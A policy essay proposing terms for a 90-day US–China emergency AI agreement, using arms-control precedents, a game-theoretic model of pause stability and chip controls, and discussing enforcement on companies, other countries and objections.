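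A critic in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* thought the SS-19 obviously circumvented the agreement. Graybeal told the senators that nobody should have thought the text prohibited the missile. He has the better legal argument, because Moscow had openly rejected the definition. But the critic was right that the missile defeated much of what Washington had hoped to achieve. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has the same weakness, since only the United States has described its specific limits.

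The agreement expired before the two governments had finished the next treaty, SALT II. The US State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that American officials considered an extension in 1977. David Aaron pointed out that a Soviet refusal would be undesirable, and they decided to do nothing for the time being. Both governments then said they would keep to the expired terms while they negotiated, according to the CIA's *Soviet-U.S. Bilateral Agreements*, which made the freeze a reciprocal unilateral measure. The Reagan administration abandoned the freeze in May 1986, more than eight years after the agreement expired, partly because of compliance disputes that the commission had failed to settle.

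### Six months at a time with Iran

On 24 November 2013, Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, agreed on the *Joint Plan of Action* (E3+3 and Iran, 2013). Under the plan, Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 percent for six months and get rid of its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, which was much closer to bomb material. Iran would not expand its enrichment plants or start its reactor at Arak. It could continue low-level enrichment and its existing research, so the freeze covered only the most dangerous work.

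The International Atomic Energy Agency checked compliance. Its inspectors gained daily access to the two main enrichment plants, which they had previously visited every few weeks. They also visited Arak at least once a month, instead of every three months or longer, according to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension*. Even with inspectors already in the country, the parties needed 57 days to settle the practical details before the freeze began on 20 January 2014.

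In return, the six powers suspended some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in eight payments. The White House schedule, which the United States Institute of Peace reproduced in *White House* (2014), set a date for each payment. Two payments of $450 million depended on how much enriched uranium Iran had diluted. The last payment, of $550 million, was due on the final day, once inspectors had confirmed that Iran had met all its commitments. At every stage Iran had more money to gain by continuing. The powers also kept most of their leverage, because about $100 billion of Iranian funds stayed blocked or restricted.

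A joint commission met at least monthly and referred decisions to senior diplomats. In November 2014 the inspectors reported that Iran was feeding uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge. Iran said the agreement allowed this, and the United States said the text was ambiguous. Iran agreed to stop the tests, according to the Arms Control Association, so the United States got the result it wanted without making Iran admit a violation.

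The parties extended the Joint Plan in July and November 2014, adding commitments each time. They reached the comprehensive agreement on 14 July 2015, almost 18 months after the six-month freeze began, according to the Arms Control Association. The plan has no withdrawal clause. It describes each side's measures as voluntary, so either could have stopped at any time. The American administration promised to refrain from new nuclear-related sanctions only within the president's powers, which left Congress free to act.

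### Terms for an AI agreement

The last column below suggests terms for an emergency agreement between the United States and China.

| Term | Interim Agreement, 1972 | Joint Plan, 2013 | Emergency AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | Five years | Six months | 90 days |
| Renewal | None signed; both sides kept to the terms after expiry | By mutual consent | By written consent, after a review on day 60 |
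| Benefits | The other side's restraint | Sanctions relief in dated payments | Matched restraints, one step at a time |
| Disputes | Commission, twice a year | Commission, at least monthly | Technical staff within 48 hours, senior officials within a week |
| Exit | Six months' notice | No clause | Two weeks' notice, with seals and inspectors in place until the end |

Ninety days would allow three rounds of inspections. If renewal required both sides' consent, either could threaten to let the agreement lapse to win concessions. But automatic renewal would make governments slower to sign. The review on day 60 is a compromise, because it gives both sides a month to settle disagreements before the deadline.

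Matched steps would work like the withdrawal of Indian and Pakistani troops in 1987. For example, both governments could first suspend the type of agent involved in the incident, then exchange lists of data centres, and then admit inspectors to one site each. Neither would take the next step until the other had completed the previous one. The cash payments to Iran are a less useful precedent here, because both parties to an AI agreement would restrain themselves.

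The agreement should also distinguish between kinds of breach. If a company filed a report late, it could have a few days to correct the mistake. If the two sides disagreed about whether the text allowed an activity, the company could stop the activity while experts discussed it, as Iran did with its centrifuge. A hidden training run would be far more serious, and the other side should then be free to resume the same kind of training at once.

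The remaining terms should stay in force even then. When the United States stopped sending oil to North Korea in 2002, the dispute over uranium enrichment also ended the freeze on plutonium. For the same reason, the incident channel, which governments would need most after a breach, should be a separate arrangement with no end date.

### Why a long pause gets harder to keep

A longer pause can leave the leading country less time to respond if its rival secretly restarts, a problem that a 90-day pause mostly avoids. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind, in which both stop making their AI more capable but keep installing chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but even if nobody cheats, the follower gains chips every month, so the later it restarts, the faster it can reach the leader's frozen level.

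Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles once a year.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. This is because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from learning the leader's methods, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. If the follower's own research speed stayed constant during the catch-up, the time in months would be

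*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*.

Here *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is the initial speed of that learning divided by the speed of the follower's own research. With *δ* at 13.2 percent and *u* at 3.9, *T* is 12 months. After a year of pause, the follower's own research capacity has doubled, so *u* falls to 1.95 and *T* to 8.2 months. Gan's full calculation, in which research speeds up during the catch-up, gives 8.6 months.

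The next step is to ask whether each country would rather comply. Gan assigns illustrative values to the outcomes: 2.5 to a mutual pause, 3.2 to a secret restart that succeeds and 1 to an open race. If the other side discovers the restart in time, it restarts too and the race begins. Let *p* be the chance of discovery in time. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2,

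which requires *p* to be at least 32 percent. As the response window shrinks, monitors have to work faster to achieve the same chance, and this costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, 1.5 pays for a detection rate of about 5.6 percent a month, which is enough only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

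| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monthly detection rate needed | Can both sides support the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2 percent | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7 percent | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4 percent | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4 percent | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7 percent | No |

In the main example, the last point at which both countries would choose to pause is month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months.

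Gan then considers two ways to extend the pause. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, a mutual pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and they can support it until month 25.5. If monitoring instead costs half as much, they can support it until month 31.8, when the model stops applying because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause never begins.

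Slow responses also bring the last date forward. If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a breach, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, to month 10.9. In the SS-19 dispute, almost two years passed between the first test and the first American complaint in the commission. Governments in an AI pause would need to agree in advance on what they could restart and who would give the order.

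These dates are not forecasts, because the values are invented and the capability figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The pause in the model begins when AI can already automate the engineering of new AI systems. Gan also assumes that a fixed 12 months pass before a breakout by the leader becomes decisive, and that the follower wins something important just by passing the leader's frozen level. The model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the risk that inspectors will learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

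Small changes to the assumptions have large effects. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause is possible at the original monitoring cost. If the game uses the higher risks of catastrophe from the underlying scenario, both sides can support a pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first the leader would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible.

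The more reliable result is that the window shrinks as compute grows, which happens in every version of the model that has a window. This poses a difficulty for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause would need cheaper monitoring, verified safety work or some other way to preserve the response window. For example, the two countries could limit the installation of new chips as well, since their growing number shortens the catch-up time, but that would be a much larger concession than a pause in training.

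### Chips and the American lead

Export controls are the most obvious thing for the two governments to bargain over, but Washington has so far kept them out of the talks. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said four days later that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China was ordering few of them because it wanted to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips.

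In Gan's model, a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, which gives the United States a reason to keep the controls during a pause. At the original monitoring cost, a follower that relies entirely on its own research and has as much compute as the leader must be at least 11.6 months behind for a pause to begin. That minimum falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. If Washington sold more chips in exchange for Chinese restraint, it would have less time to respond when that restraint ended.

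Beijing would see the same chip controls as part of the competition it was being asked to suspend. A freeze would keep China in second place while the United States continued to limit its supply of chips. The Joint Plan suggests a modest way round this. The six powers promised no new nuclear-related sanctions during Iran's freeze but kept most of the old ones. Washington could similarly promise not to tighten chip controls for 90 days, while still prosecuting smugglers. The promise would expire with the agreement.

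If China wanted more, rented computing would be safer to offer than chips. An American company can cut off a remote customer in minutes, while a chip in a Chinese data centre will keep working for years after an agreement has failed. But offering rented computing would mean partly reversing the restrictions of 16 November. A few extra H200 licences would be easier to grant, though they may be worth little to China because its companies are hardly using the licences already available.

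The United States could also protect its lead without asking China for anything. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. If American laboratories guarded their methods better, their government would have more time to respond to a breakout, which would make a pause less risky.

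### Can each government order its companies to stop?

An agreement between governments would depend on companies, which would have to stop the named work, preserve their records and let inspectors in. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some training in 2026, but the US government cannot promise the Chinese government that companies will comply voluntarily.

It is unclear whether an American president could order every laboratory to stop a training run. The government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, but those controls mainly concern what foreigners may receive. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency, but a purely domestic training run does not obviously qualify. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers',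 which is different from forbidding a company to train a model. A company could also challenge an order to stop in court, and a 90-day agreement might expire before the court ruled.

Congress could remove the doubt by passing a narrow law in advance that requires each order to have an end date. It would be quicker to use contracts in which companies that work for the government agree to suspend a system within 24 hours of formal notice and to admit inspectors.

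China's written rules also leave a gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a public service, but they do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The government has many informal ways to influence a large company, so it could probably stop a training run faster than Washington could. But foreign observers would find it harder to tell whether it had done so, because an informal instruction may leave no public document.

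Early talks could usefully cover these domestic questions. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do within its own system to reduce them. Each government could at least explain which official would sign an order and how soon companies would have to obey.

### Other countries and open-weight models

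A short agreement could begin with two countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Other countries therefore matter much more to a long halt than to a 90-day one. MIRI proposes offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanctioning countries that refuse to join.

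Companies could still move forbidden work abroad within days. The order should therefore apply to each company and cover any data centre it owns or rents, in any country. American restrictions on overseas data centres already take a similar approach to Chinese customers.

Chinese analysts have a political reason to involve other countries early. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that AI governance must include developing countries and not become a closed club of a few technological powers, according to aisafetychina. The two governments could partly address this concern by publishing the agreement's text and sharing incident warnings with any country at risk. They would not need to give every country a vote on renewal, which would make quick decisions impossible.

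Cai also warns against using security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. A temporary agreement should address that concern by delaying only the release of new models that have failed a specified test. A developer that waits 90 days loses some customers but can still publish afterwards, whereas it cannot recall weights once it has released them. Because the delay would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, Beijing could fairly expect something in return, such as a promise of no new chip controls.

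### Objections to an emergency agreement

Many American officials think the leading country should not give up its lead. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said on 1 December that Washington sought strategic stability with China but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

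This is a strong argument against a long halt. MIRI itself lists the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of its proposal, and accepts it because it thinks the race could end in human extinction. A government that puts that risk much lower has little reason to agree. The argument is weaker against a short mutual pause, which preserves the capability gap. In Gan's main example, six months of compliance shorten the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 10.3 months. Bessent also accepts that some restraints fall outside the competition, since he said the rivalry had "nothing to do" with requiring human involvement in major military operations.

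Another worry is that the country that is behind will cheat. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said that China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, and that this complicated any cooperation. A country that believes this may see a pause as a chance to catch up. The SS-19 affair suggests that a determined rival will exploit any loophole in an agreement.

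Monitoring can make cheating a bad bet without catching it every time. But deterrence that works on paper may still be too weak for comfort. At the 32 percent chance of detection in Gan's example, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To reduce that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, monitors would need a detection rate of

ln(10) ÷ 12 ≈ 19 percent a month,

more than three times what either country would pay for. For the first agreement, it would be wiser to choose restrictions whose secret violation would not decide the whole competition. A hidden agent test during a 90-day suspension would be a serious breach, but it would be unlikely to give China a decisive lead. The leader could cheat too, and Beijing would have the same reason to want a limited first step.

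Rules written in a hurry may also outlast the emergency. Both governments observed the 1972 freeze for years after its end date, though they did so by choice, and Reagan was able to abandon it on his own. The new powers that each government takes over its companies are a greater danger, because officials may keep using them after the agreement has ended. MIRI acknowledges that its far broader plan creates some risk of authoritarian control. Any domestic order should therefore lapse on the same day as the agreement and require a new decision to continue.

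So far, American and Chinese negotiators have found it harder to reach agreements than to end them. The two militaries were still working on their accident-prevention memorandum in November, two months after Xi's visit to Washington. The Korea Times attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration.

The last objection is that a weak agreement could make people feel safer than they are. Lewis and colleagues made a similar criticism of the Moscow–Washington hotline. Supporters of a long verified pause have particular reason to worry. MIRI, for example, would accept only a halt that lasts until researchers can build superintelligence safely. A 90-day suspension of one kind of agent would leave in place almost everything that concerns these supporters, and politicians might present it as a solution.

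But MIRI also wants to reach its final agreement in stages, and it expects monitoring to become harder as AI chips spread. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. That would depend on how the governments used the 90 days. Counting chips, testing the incident channel and learning how quickly companies obeyed an order would make a second agreement easier to verify. The objection would be right if the governments only announced a suspension and renewed it every three months.
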